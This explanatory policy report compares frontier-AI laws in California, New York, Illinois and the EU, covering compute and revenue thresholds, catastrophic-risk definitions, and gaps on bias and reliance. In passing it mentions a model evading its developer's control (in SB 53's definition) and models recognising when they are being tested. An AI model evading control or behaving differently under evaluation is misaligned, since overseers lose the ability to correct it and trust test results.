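California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with certain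 weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

The law excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This resembles a test of marginal risk, except that it ignores what other AI models already offer.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that it also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. These developers must publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent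 audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

| Law | What brings a model or developer under it | Does it measure reach? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic risk) | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations, or a decision by the Commission | Yes, partly by counting users |
| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Only indirectly, through revenue |
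| New York RAISE Act | Frontier development and revenue above $500 million | Only indirectly, through revenue |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | No direct count of users |

Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of how many people use its models. A free open-weight model may have millions of users and earn its developer almost nothing.

### Why training compute is a weakening proxy

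Regulators use training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, because developers can estimate it before the model exists. The Frontier Model Forum says compute thresholds are the easiest to measure but notes that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. It suggests using compute to decide which models to examine and then comparing their capabilities with those of a reference model.

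In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave new evidence of the problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

Those models therefore fall below California's threshold, even though they include some of the most capable in the world. Anthropic may still have duties under the law if it has trained a larger model. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it is more likely to cover them, and the Commission can add models below it.

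A fixed compute threshold will miss more and more dangerous models if algorithms keep improving. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* in December 2025 that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 15 months. Lowering the threshold to keep up would also cover old, inefficient models that pose little risk.

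Training compute also excludes the compute used to run a model. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview suggested that running the same model with more compute can make it more dangerous. Direct tests of capability avoid some of these problems, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and developers have to decide which skills to test for.

### Which rules cover bias and reliance

California's law covers catastrophes from misuse or loss of control, but not most of the harm that a clinic is likely to see. If a model overlooked the same unusual description of chest pain at 3,000 clinics and 60 patients died, the deaths would not count as a catastrophe under the law, because the model would not have helped to build a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control. The law also would not cover a model that marks down Black applicants.

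The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader because it includes effects on fundamental rights, which could cover discrimination. But the final version of its voluntary code of practice for developers, published in July 2025, singles out four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Other parts of the AI Act address bias and reliance more directly. They apply to high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and triaging emergency patients, whatever the size of the model. Developers must check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and must design their systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. In July 2026, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment had postponed these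 duties until December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

People closely followed biased advice in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, so awareness may not be enough. Requiring employers to run paired tests, or clinics to plant errors and count how many their staff catch, would show whether human oversight works.

In the United States, older laws can cover some harms that the new state laws do not. The cases against Workday and OpenAI rest on such laws. Illinois has also amended its Human Rights Act to cover employers whose use of AI leads to discrimination. These laws mostly work after someone has been harmed and can trace the harm to a cause, which is difficult for a rejected job applicant.

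None of these laws limits how heavily institutions may depend on one model. The EU's count of business users measures how widely a model is used, so 10,000 clinics that check every output count the same as 10,000 that check none.
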